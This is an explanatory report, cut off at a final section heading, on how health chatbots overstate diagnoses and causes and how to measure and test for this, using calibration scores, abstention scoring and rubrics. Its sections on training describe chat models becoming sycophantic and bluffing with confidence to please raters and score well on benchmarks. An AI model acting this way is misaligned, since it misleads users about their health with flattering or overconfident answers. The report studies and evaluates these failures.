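# Limiting Overconfident Diagnostic and Causal Claims by Conversational AI

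## Diagnostic and causal claims, and why chatbots overstate them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language using large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece from patterns in their training text. Many people now use them for health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness in January, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported more than 300 million a week in July. A March poll by the health-policy research organisation KFF (2026) found that 32% of US adults had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of those who asked about physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, so for a large minority the chatbot may have been the only adviser.

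A quarter of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, according to the Pew Research Center survey *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). These users are asking for a diagnosis and a cause, and chatbots often supply both, sometimes with more certainty than the evidence allows. Developers, buyers and regulators have to decide whether and how to limit such answers.

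### Five replies to one question

Suppose a user who started an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood-pressure tablet, three weeks ago now has a dry cough, and asks a chatbot what is wrong and whether the tablet caused it. Such questions are common. HealthDay reports that 46% of recent AI health users in a West Health-Gallup poll had asked about medication side effects. The case is also a fair test because dry cough is a well-known side effect of ACE inhibitors, but coughs have many other causes.

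A chatbot could reply in at least five ways.

| Reply | Example wording | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| General information | "ACE inhibitors cause a dry cough in some people. It can start weeks after the first tablet." | A general causal claim |
| List of possible explanations | "This could come from the tablet, a recent cold, asthma, acid reflux or, less often, a heart or lung problem." | A differential diagnosis |
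| Advice on urgency | "Call your prescriber or pharmacist this week and keep taking the tablet until then. Get emergency help if your face, lips or tongue swell or you struggle to breathe." | Triage |
| Probable diagnosis | "This is probably an ACE-inhibitor cough." | A diagnostic claim and a causal claim about one person, both with a hedge |
| Flat statement of illness and cause | "You have an ACE-inhibitor cough. The tablet caused it." | The same two claims, without the hedge |

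A diagnostic claim is a statement that a particular person has, probably has, or does not have a particular condition. A negative claim such as "It isn't pneumonia" needs as much support as a positive diagnosis, even though it may sound like simple reassurance.

A causal claim is a statement that one thing produces another. It can be general (this drug causes cough) or about one person (this drug caused your cough). Good evidence for the general claim doesn't establish the individual one, because a user on an ACE inhibitor can still have a cough from a cold. Diagnostic and causal claims are easy to confuse in this example because the name "ACE-inhibitor cough" includes a cause. A chatbot that uses the name tells the user both what the condition is and what caused it.

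A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, ordered by likelihood or by danger. The cough list might start with the tablet or a cold if ordered by likelihood, but would start with heart and lung conditions if ordered by danger. Listing a condition is not a claim that the user has it, although someone who reads only the first line may take it as one.

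Triage is advice on how urgently and where to seek care. Under-triage advises too little urgency and over-triage too much. Triage often needs no diagnosis. For example, a swelling tongue is an emergency whatever the cause.

### Wrong, overconfident and directive replies

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people send the same message about the cough, the chatbot tells each of them flatly that the tablet is the cause, and it is right in 70 cases. All 100 replies are overconfident, including the 70 correct ones, because the wording implies near-certainty and the tablet is the cause only 70% of the time. Saying "probably" would have matched that rate, though 30 of the replies would still have named the wrong cause.

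Overconfidence means stating or implying a higher chance of being right than the record of such answers supports. It is a property of a way of answering, so checking one reply against one patient cannot reveal it. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct, and the next section explains how it is scored. A reply can also be wrong without being overconfident. If a chatbot says a cough is "possibly reflux, but I can't tell from this" and it turns out to be asthma, the reply does no harm to calibration.

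A directive reply pushes the user to act, as in "stop taking the tablet" or "call your prescriber this week". The second example does this without giving a diagnosis. Firm direction can be right even when the feared condition is unlikely. If there is a one-in-twenty chance of something dangerous, a chatbot can tell the user to go to an emergency department without overstating that chance.

These differences matter when designing a product limit, a rule or mechanism that narrows what a chatbot may say. A ban on naming illnesses does not stop a chatbot from giving bad instructions. Adding "probably" to every answer may bring the stated confidence closer to how often the chatbot is right, but it does not change the answers' accuracy. Even without an instruction, an unhedged claim may lead a user to stop taking a tablet that was controlling their blood pressure.

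### Why the wording need not follow the odds

Developers build a chat model in stages. They first train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, which it does by computing a probability for every possible next token. The resulting base model continues text but is an unreliable conversation partner. Developers then train it on examples of good replies. Next, people pick the better of two replies, over many pairs, and developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the chat model so that its replies score higher on the reward model. Researchers call all the training after the base model post-training.

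The model generates "probably" and "definitely" in the same way as any other token. A high probability for "definitely" means that the word fits the reply so far, given the sort of reply that training favoured. It doesn't measure the chance that the tablet caused this user's cough. In the procedure as described, nobody later finds out what caused the cough and marks down overconfident replies. The raters see only the text. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper about this kind of training, argues that raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong reply to a hedged, accurate one because the confident reply looks more complete. The reward model learns this preference, and the chat model learns it from the reward model.

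There is direct evidence that post-training damages calibration, at least in models' internal probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models and their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers that each model had given a probability of at least 95%. The base models each produced between 38 and 104 of these errors, and the chat versions each produced between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. In one model, Mistral-7B, about 4% of the base version's answers at that level of confidence were wrong, compared with 25% of the chat version's.

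The questions were trivia, the models were small by current standards, and users never see the probability. Still, the result fits the account of training above. The effect can also be reduced. Huang and colleagues cut near-certain errors by up to 35% when they capped how far the model could favour one answer over another in the preference stage of training.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tried to separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, the hidden markers that distinguish the user's messages from the assistant's replies. They tested a smaller and a larger version of each of three open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and widened the gap between confidence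 and accuracy by 13.1. The chat format widened the gap by another 2.7. Huang and colleagues also hold post-training mainly responsible, but their counts are less clear-cut. When they removed the chat format, near-certain errors fell by about half in one model and by more than 80% in another, but remained 4 to 14 times the base level. Both post-training and the chat format therefore seem to contribute to overconfidence, but how much each contributes is unsettled.

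The main experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed only whose answer it appeared to be. A model received a question and one candidate answer, placed either in its own earlier reply or in the user's message, then rated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers tested every correct and incorrect option for each question and collected the ratings in three ways: the probability of the token "true", a percentage, and a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

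All six models gave higher ratings to the answer presented as their own. The average difference on MMLU was 16 points by the first method, 18 by the second and 27 by the third, which the paper's abstract gives as up to 26%. Individual models ranged from under 2 points for the larger Llama to 46 for the larger Qwen3. The ratings were also incoherent. Only one of the four options can be right, so the four ratings should add up to 100%, but their total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, for answers presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% for answers presented as the user's.

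The same bias appeared on two other benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and on a version of MMLU without answer options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also showed it, with differences of 8 to 22 points. The size of the effect in current health conversations is unknown, because none of these benchmarks consists of patients describing symptoms and OpenAI has since released newer models. Still, the direction is consistent enough to matter in practice. If the user with the cough gets the flat statement and asks "are you sure?", the model has to rate its own answer, as it did when it produced the inflated ratings. Asking the original question again may not help much either. Huang and colleagues drew ten fresh answers to each question that a chat model had got wrong with near-certainty, and in 68% of cases the model gave the same wrong answer.

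### What the conversation adds

The user with the cough hasn't said most of what a clinician would want to know, such as whether a cold came first, whether the cough began before they started the tablet, whether they have asthma, fever or breathlessness, and what other medicines they take. Such omissions are normal. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) studied 11,000 real health conversations from public chatbot logs. The average user message was 24 tokens long, and 55% of the conversations ended after a single exchange. Some users asked for a diagnosis or treatment first and gave the relevant history later. One asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and untreatable.

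A careful reply to such a message would ask for the missing information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested how often five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, gave an answer when they should have asked for more information, held back or sent the person to care. The models did worst on questions that, like the one about the cough, lacked context but showed no sign of danger. They wrongly gave an answer to 73% to 96% of these, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 36% of questions that lacked context and sounded urgent.

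These rates are not rates of overconfident diagnosis. In one case that Handler and colleagues describe, a patient reported recurrent hand tremors and got a detailed differential diagnosis, interim advice and a recommendation to follow up, but the reply scored only 0.08 on the physicians' criteria. By that standard, a list of possible explanations for the cough might fail too. In addition, language models did the grading, though separate graders agreed well. Products have also changed since then. OpenAI wrote in July that GPT-5.5 Instant, its model for free users, had become better at asking for relevant context and explaining uncertainty, but it gave no figures for either improvement.

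Chatbots answer too early even when they have the medical knowledge to diagnose the case correctly. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) split 1,035 written cases into pieces and gave them to 11 models one piece at a time. When the diagnostic question came at the start, with an instruction to wait for enough evidence, the models still gave over 55% of their answers within the first two turns. On the largest group of cases, GPT-5-mini was right 76.5% of the time when it first answered and 94.8% of the time once it had the whole case. When the question came at the end, it scored 95.0%. A user who stops after one exchange sees only the less accurate first answer.

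In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test with simulated patients, models diagnosed better when the same clinical facts were described in more organised and medically precise language. A patient with little health knowledge who talked about "eating too much salt" got generic stomach and bowel labels. When a better-informed version of the patient stressed rapid weight gain and swelling, the model asked the key question about breathlessness when lying down. If a chatbot sounds equally firm in both conversations, its answer to the less articulate patient is more overconfident.

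The wording of a question can also suggest an answer, as in "Did the tablet cause it?" Paruchuri and colleagues found leading questions in about 23% of messages that asked about treatment, such as whether a particular drug will work for a particular condition. Many were harmless, but when two clinicians reviewed 75 of them, both judged the proposed treatment inappropriate in 18.

Leading questions matter because chat models tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with what the user seems to believe even when it is mistaken. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how training on human preferences can strengthen this tendency. If the reward model gives replies that endorse the user's belief a higher average score than replies that do not, training to increase that score pushes the chat model towards agreement. The gap in scores starts with bias in the raters' choices. In the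 paper's experiments, such gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration.

Sycophancy and the ownership effect, in which models rate their own answers above the user's, can operate at different moments. Sycophancy influences which answer the model gives, while the ownership effect inflates the model's rating of that answer afterwards. The two findings therefore need not conflict, though Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out the contrast between them. If a user suspects the tablet, the chatbot could present that suspicion as its own conclusion, then rate it highly when asked how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test that sequence, and it would be worth testing with questions like the one about the cough.

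## How to measure overconfidence

To measure overconfidence, a tester collects cases with known diagnoses, records the chatbot's answer and confidence for each, and compares the confidence with how often the answers were right. The harder parts are choosing the cases and deciding what counts as the chatbot's confidence, and these choices can change the result several-fold.

### Collecting cases with known answers

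Exam questions are the easiest source of cases because they come with an answer key. Synthetic patients also have a known answer, since a program starts from an illness and generates the symptoms. Real consultations are closer to what users write, but the doctor's recorded diagnosis may be wrong. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used 171 synthetic cases, 231 doctor-patient dialogues and 181 licensing-exam cases, and removed the answer options from the exam cases so that the model had to name a diagnosis itself. For the user with the cough, the answer would have to come from follow-up, such as whether the cough cleared after the prescriber changed the tablet.

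The mix of cases in a test set matters as much as the number of cases. Suppose the tablet causes 70% of the coughs in a test set, but only 30% of the coughs among a product's real users, most of whom have colds. A chatbot that always gives a 70% chance that the tablet is the cause would be calibrated on the test set but 40 percentage points too confident with real users.

The tester also has to decide beforehand what counts as correct, including whether "drug side effect" matches "ACE-inhibitor cough" and how much credit, if any, a differential diagnosis earns for listing the right condition third. Researchers who collect free-text answers often use a language model to judge whether they match the correct one. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) did so in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* and had human experts check the model's grading.

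### Obtaining a confidence for each answer

The simplest method is to ask the chatbot for a percentage along with its answer. This works with any product, but the percentage is also generated text, and it can change for reasons unrelated to the patient. Ren and colleagues made three versions of each consultation, each repeating one or two turns in different words without adding information. The confidence that Llama 3.1 stated for a case typically varied across the versions by 48% of its average. Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer, as the previous section described. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made use of this bias by showing the model its own answer as if the user had proposed it, then asking for a rating. The ratings came closer to the truth in all six models they tested.

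A tester can estimate a model's confidence without asking for it by combining the probabilities the model assigned to each token of its answer, for example by averaging them. Outside testers may not be able to do this, because makers of closed products often don't expose these probabilities. Token probabilities also reflect how predictable the wording is more than how confident the model is in the diagnosis. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a model gave the wrong diagnosis "anticholinergic toxicity", which it splits into five tokens. The model was very unsure of the first token, "Ant", but once it had written that, it assigned high probabilities to the rest of the term. The average was therefore 0.754, which is fairly high for a guess.

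A tester can also ask the same question 10 or 20 times and count how often the chatbot gives the same diagnosis. This needs no access to the model's internals, though it multiplies the computation required. But a model can be consistently wrong. Given only a fever, a model might answer "flu" nearly every time because flu is common in its training text, although a cold or pneumonia would fit as well.

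None of these methods measures how confident a reply sounds to the user. A chatbot that states 60% confidence when a tester asks may still write "You have an ACE-inhibitor cough", with no percentage, to a user who doesn't ask. To measure the wording, the tester shows the replies to people who don't know the diagnosis and asks how likely each reply makes it sound. This is slow, and readers disagree about words such as "probably" (see the section on disclaimers). Ren and colleagues compared 27 ways of estimating confidence, none of which used readers.

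A simpler way to measure a model's stated confidence is to have it choose from a fixed list of phrases, each assigned a number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced seven phrases evenly, from 0% for "very low" to 100% for "very high". This spacing is a convention, and under it a wrong answer given with "very high" confidence is scored as if the model had claimed to be certain.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

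Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins that are each 10 points wide, finds the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Take 100 diagnoses, given at two levels of confidence.

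| Confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

The Brier score is calculated from individual answers, so it needs no bins. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, so the first 60 diagnoses add 42 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.81 = 15. At 60% confidence, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36, so the other 40 add 22 × 0.16 + 18 × 0.36 = 10. The total is 25 over 100 diagnoses, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. A chatbot that gave 50% confidence every time would also score 0.25, however many of its diagnoses were right.

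Now suppose the chatbot gives the same diagnoses but restates its confidences as 70% and 55%. The calibration error falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.225. Both improve only because the chatbot states lower confidence, and 36 of the 100 patients still get a wrong diagnosis.

Confidence figures can have zero calibration error and still not show which diagnoses to trust. The chatbot is right in 64 of the 100 cases, so if it said "64%" every time, its calibration error would also be zero. The Brier score partly reflects this problem, because always saying "64%" scores 0.230, slightly worse than the 0.225 for the restated two-level confidences. AUROC measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Always saying "64%" gives 0.5,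 the same as chance. The two-level confidences give 0.58 both before and after the restatement, because lowering the numbers did not change their order.

The binning can also distort the result. Byun and colleagues point out that a severely overconfident model puts most of its answers near 100%, which leaves too few in the other bins for a reliable estimate. They prefer bins that each hold the same number of answers. On one set of questions, the error left after they corrected the confidences was 0.038 with equal-width bins and 0.109 with equally filled ones.

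The method of obtaining confidences can also change the measured calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the chat version of Qwen3-30B on the same multiple-choice questions using four methods. Its calibration error was 0.14 from the probabilities of the answer letters, 0.19 from the probability of the token "true", 0.57 from phrases and 0.68 from stated percentages. All four figures cover the wrong options as well as the right ones. A calibration error in a product's documentation therefore means little unless the maker describes how they obtained it.

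*A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (2025) notes that machine-learning researchers often treat an error below 0.15 as acceptable, but that no clinical standard exists. The confidences in the worked example have an error of 0.14, which would be acceptable by that threshold, even though their Brier score is no better than that from always giving 50% confidence.

### A score that rewards abstention

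These measures apply only when the chatbot answers. A product that can decline to give a diagnosis or cause when the evidence is too thin needs a score that shows when declining was the better choice. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The tester picks a threshold t, tells the model what it is, and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

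The penalty follows from the threshold. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when this is positive. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

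At a threshold of 75%, the overconfident chatbot in the worked example would answer the 60 cases in which it claims 90% confidence and abstain on the rest. It would gain 42 points and lose 54, for a total of −12. If that confidence were corrected to 70%, it would abstain on all 100 cases and score 0. On an ordinary exam, it would score 64 points by answering everything.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that ordinary benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, which amounts to a confidence threshold of zero for answering. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" is worth nothing, so guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine used this kind of marking and gave no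 credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies against a rubric, but "I don't know" may still score below an answer containing made-up facts.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models always act as if they are taking an exam because developers tune them to do well on such benchmarks. A few extra tests for made-up facts won't help much if the main leaderboards still reward guesses, so they want the main benchmarks to state a threshold and apply the penalty. The mathematics of the scoring is not in dispute, but the claim that scoring is a major reason why models bluff rests on an argument about incentives rather than an experiment. Any such effect would be in addition to the effects of chat training described in the previous section.

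A tester can use the confidence-threshold rule before leaderboards adopt it. Kalai and colleagues suggest running the same questions at several thresholds and comparing accuracy and errors. If the tester tells the chatbot to answer only when it is more than 90% confident, more than 90% of the answers it gives should be right. This checks the chatbot's behaviour directly and does not require it to state its confidence as a percentage.

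The rule has two weaknesses in medicine. It gives no credit for asking a useful question, which is often the best reply to the message about the cough. It also penalizes every error equally, though calling reflux a cold is much less serious than calling heart failure a cold. Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but they think this is impractical for general benchmarks because harm depends on the use and the user. It is more practical for a single health product, where a tester could set a threshold of 95% for "it isn't your heart" and 60% for "this sounds like a cold". The next section covers the harm ratings needed to set such thresholds.

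### Results on diagnosis as evidence accumulates

Ren and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of methods. They gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 each case in six stages, from a single turn or sentence up to the whole case, and asked for a diagnosis at every stage. Accuracy rose roughly linearly as the models received more information. A good confidence measure should rise too, and should be higher for right diagnoses than for wrong ones.

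GPT-4.1's stated percentages did very well on the first test. With the best way of asking, their average correlated with accuracy across the six stages at 0.98 to 0.99, depending on the dataset. They did poorly on the second test, with an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.68. The model's confidence rose as the consultation went on, but it was a weak guide to whether a particular diagnosis was right. The correlation also rests on only six points and ignores the overall level of confidence, so a model that was 30 points too confident at every stage could still have a correlation of 1. Ren and colleagues did not report calibration error, which would have revealed that kind of overconfidence.

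The methods based on token probabilities and on repeated answers were erratic. On Llama 3.1, one token-based measure had an AUROC of 0.77 on the exam cases but 0.50, no better than chance, on the synthetic patients. A tester who validated it only on exam questions would have missed its failure in the consultations.

Ren and colleagues argue that a model's confidence in a diagnosis should reflect whether there is enough information to support it, as well as whether it is correct. "Food poisoning" may be correct for a patient with stomach pain and a fever, but appendicitis fits those symptoms too. Their method, MedConf, has the model name a diagnosis and retrieve medical texts about it. The model then lists the expected symptoms, marks each as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient said, and derives its confidence from that list. For the cough, the model would mark the timing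 as missing, because nobody had yet asked whether the cough began before the first tablet.

MedConf reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80 across the two models and three datasets, which is better than the other methods but far from reliable. The researchers also used MedConf and two other confidence measures to decide when a simulated doctor should stop asking questions. With average token probability, the consultation ended after about 5 utterances and the diagnosis was right 24% of the time. With the model's stated confidence percentages, accuracy rose to 36%, but the consultation took 25 utterances. MedConf reached the same accuracy in 18.

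### Results on medical images

Byun and colleagues tested eight open models from three families on questions about radiology images and estimated confidence from 20 repeated answers. All eight were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-32B, the most accurate, was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 95%. Larger models were generally more accurate but no better calibrated, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

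Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, asked four smaller models 1,179 closed (such as yes-or-no) questions and had them state their confidence. Average calibration error ranged from 0.26 to 0.44. The worst model, a biomedically trained version of LLaVA, had an AUROC of 0.49, so its stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Du and colleagues suspect that medical fine-tuning damages calibration, but the model with the lowest error, MedVLM-R1, was also a medical one.

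Du and colleagues warned the models that confident errors would be penalized, which slightly lowered the average calibration error of the biomedical LLaVA but raised that of the other three. Challenging the model's answer and having a second model reassess the confidence worked better, reducing the biomedical LLaVA's error from 0.44 to 0.26. Byun and colleagues kept the prompts unchanged and corrected the confidence scores afterwards with Platt scaling, which uses cases with known answers to fit a curve from raw confidence to actual accuracy. In the worked example, 90% was restated as 70%, and Platt scaling makes this kind of correction systematically. It reduced the average calibration error of the mid-sized models' stated confidences from 0.24 to 0.04 on closed questions and from 0.42 to 0.04 on open ones.

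This is the easiest fix in these studies, but it can't separate a right answer from a wrong one when both have the same raw confidence. To separate them better, Byun and colleagues added a second signal that measures how the model's answers shifted after a slight change to the image. This raised AUROC by 5.3 points on average, and 100 to 200 labelled cases were enough to fit it. The corrected confidence score helps a user only if the product uses it, for instance by rewording the reply or abstaining.

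Many of the image questions ask which organ or type of scan a picture shows, so the figures don't apply to a typed message about a cough. They do show that a larger or more medically specialized model is not necessarily better calibrated.

### Results on revising a judgement

A chatbot can also be overconfident in how much it changes its judgment when it learns something new. Medical schools test this kind of revision with script concordance tests, which Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe as a way to assess reasoning in uncertain situations. Each item gives a short case and a hypothesis, adds a fact, and asks how the fact changes the likelihood of the hypothesis. An item about the cough might propose the tablet as the cause, then add that the cough began two days before the first dose. Another might add that the patient takes the tablet in the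 evening, which should not change the likelihood. Items have no single right answer, and examinees score according to how well they agree with a panel of experts.

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, McCoy and colleagues tested ten language models on 750 such items and compared the models with medical students, residents and attending physicians. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. The better models matched or beat students on several of the tests but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. The models chose the ends of the scale too often and gave weight to facts that the experts thought changed nothing.

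An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, found that the reasoning model o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, and PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible. But o3, also a reasoning model, ranked first, which counts against a general rule that reasoning models do worse. The scores also measure agreement with experts rather than diagnostic accuracy, because nobody followed up the patients.

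*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested models on the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients whose outcomes were known. At successive points, the models estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Some prompts contained only the current data, and others also included the model's previous estimate. In the main model, Qwen3-8B, including the previous estimate made the new one worse in 46% of cases and better in 30%. It made all eight models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, less accurate on average.

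The researchers then kept the patient's data fixed and raised the earlier estimate they supplied from 10% to 90%, which raised the new estimate by 26 points. When they instead kept the earlier estimate fixed and changed the evidence, strong signs of worsening raised the new estimate by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by only 26. Instructions to look at the evidence first did not eliminate the problem.

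Qwen3-8B did poorly at this task with or without the earlier estimates. Its Brier score was 0.281 without them and 0.284 with them, both worse than the 0.25 for always saying "50%". A model this inaccurate may rely more on whatever number it is shown than a stronger model would. Still, the set-up resembles a chat, where the first answer stays in view. If the chatbot has blamed the tablet and the user then mentions that the whole family has a cold, a tester should compare the revised answer with the one the chatbot gives when it gets all the facts at once.

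Zeng and Zhang found that neutral facts left the estimates unchanged, which seems to contradict McCoy and colleagues. The results probably differ because Zeng and Zhang's neutral facts were plainly neutral, while a script concordance item includes a detail that might seem relevant.

### Results for recent models

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the newest model with a medical calibration result in these studies. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested it and four older or smaller models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 was right 82% to 84% of the time, and its stated confidence was slightly below its accuracy. The other four models were overconfident.

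The same researchers added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete, and accuracy hardly changed. That is reasonable, since they had not removed any details. In a harder version, they replaced the correct option with "insufficient information". Models differed widely in how often they chose it, and some kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence. The test is useful but narrow. It keeps all the patient's details, so a model can pass by ruling out the other answers, whereas a chatbot given only the message about the cough has to identify which facts are missing.

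GPT-5 has had several successors, and the October 2026 work by Zeng and Zhang used small open models, so the studies do not show how well calibrated the chatbots in use in December 2026 were. A buyer who wants to know has to measure calibration or get the figure from the maker. The studies do show which failures to test for and how large they can be.

### How a good score can mislead

The encouraging result for GPT-5 comes from exam questions, whose writers have already picked out the relevant facts. *LLMs Fall Short on Clinical Reasoning Tasks* describes a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* that tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 standard cases, revealing the details of each case in the order a clinician would learn them. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that the models did well at diagnosis once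 they had comprehensive information but poorly at differential diagnosis when information was lacking. Fang and colleagues found a similar gap between a model's first answer and its answer after seeing the whole case. A test for a consumer chatbot should therefore use messages as short as real ones and score the first diagnosis the chatbot volunteers, because many users leave after one exchange.

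A good average can also hide overconfidence in the cases that matter most. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 diagnoses at 90% confidence and 900 are right, so its overall calibration error is zero. Of these patients, 950 have a minor condition, and the chatbot correctly diagnoses 890 of them (94%). The other 50 have a dangerous condition, and it correctly diagnoses only 10 of them (20%). The average misses this overconfidence because slight underconfidence in the much larger group offsets it.

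The remedy is to calculate separate scores for dangerous conditions, for negative claims such as "it isn't pneumonia", and for any group of users who describe their symptoms less well. Evaluators need to deliberately collect enough cases from small groups, because chance has a large effect on results from small samples. If a chatbot is right in 45 of 50 dangerous cases, its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 79% to 96%. It also helps to count wrong answers given with confidence above a high cut-off, which Tahermazandarani and colleagues call the unsafe confident error rate. In the worked example, with the cut-off at 90%, the rate is 18%. Restating the confidence as 70% brings the rate to zero without correcting any diagnoses, so this measure isn't enough on its own.

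Finally, a maker can improve the score by making the chatbot vaguer. A chatbot that answers "possibly the tablet, but it could be many things" to every message about a cough will rarely be overconfident, and one that always abstains will never be overconfident. Under the abstention rule, always abstaining scores 0, which beats the −12 of the overconfident chatbot in the worked example. Neither chatbot helps a user whose cough has an obvious or urgent explanation. A test report should therefore give the share of cases in which the chatbot committed to an answer and the error rate among those answers. The test should also include some cases with strong evidence, such as a user whose cough went away when they stopped the tablet and came back when they restarted it, and count a vague reply to those as a failure.

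## How to test a product for harmful answers

A perfectly calibrated chatbot can still harm its users. Suppose it tells the user with the cough, "There's a 70% chance that the tablet is causing this, so stop taking it", and the tablet is the cause in 70% of such cases. The stated confidence is right, but a user who follows the advice may lose control of their blood pressure. The reply also doesn't warn that a swollen tongue needs emergency care. Calibration scores only compare confidence with correctness, so they don't detect bad instructions, missing warnings or anything the user misunderstood.

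A harm test has to count both the harmful advice a chatbot gives (errors of commission) and the necessary advice it leaves out (errors of omission). Written cases can check for both cheaply. Tests with people cost more, but they show whether people understand the advice.

### Answers graded against a rubric

A rubric lists what a good reply to a particular message should and shouldn't contain, with points for each criterion. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies this method to 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench drew on 262 physicians in 60 countries. They wrote the criteria and gave each one positive or negative points. A language model checks a reply against every criterion, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

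A rubric for the message about the cough might look like this, with invented criteria and points.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency help if their face, lips or tongue swell | +10 |
| Asks whether the cough began before the first tablet | +7 |
| Presents the tablet as one of several possible causes | +5 |
| Tells the user to stop the tablet without contacting the prescriber | −8 |

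A reply that asks about the timing and mentions several causes earns 12 of 22 points (55%), although it never mentions swelling. A reply that gives the emergency warning and mentions several causes, but tells the user to stop the tablet, earns 7 points (32%). A buyer can't tell from either total which mistake the chatbot made, and should therefore ask for the results on each safety criterion.

HealthBench treats uncertainty and emergency referral as separate themes. For uncertainty, physicians judged whether more information could settle the question. A good reply asks for that information if it could, and admits the doubt if it couldn't. Hedging loses points where there is no real doubt. Physicians also sorted the emergency conversations by whether emergency care was needed, needed only if some further fact was true, or not needed. A chatbot therefore can't get full marks by hedging every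 answer or telling everyone to seek emergency care.

The survey reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year but remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for context. Their worst-case scores, which count only the worst of several replies to the same conversation, were about a third lower. Each user gets only one reply, which may be the worst one, so a tester should report the worst-case score as well as the average.

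OpenAI has since released a successor for clinical work, *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks et al., 2026). It uses physicians' conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians, and at least three physicians worked on the rubric for each. GPT-5.4 outscored doctors who had unlimited time and web access, according to OpenAI's results as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. That is a strong result for a tool that helps clinicians, but the users were physicians, who know which facts to include.

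### Clinical cases rated for harm

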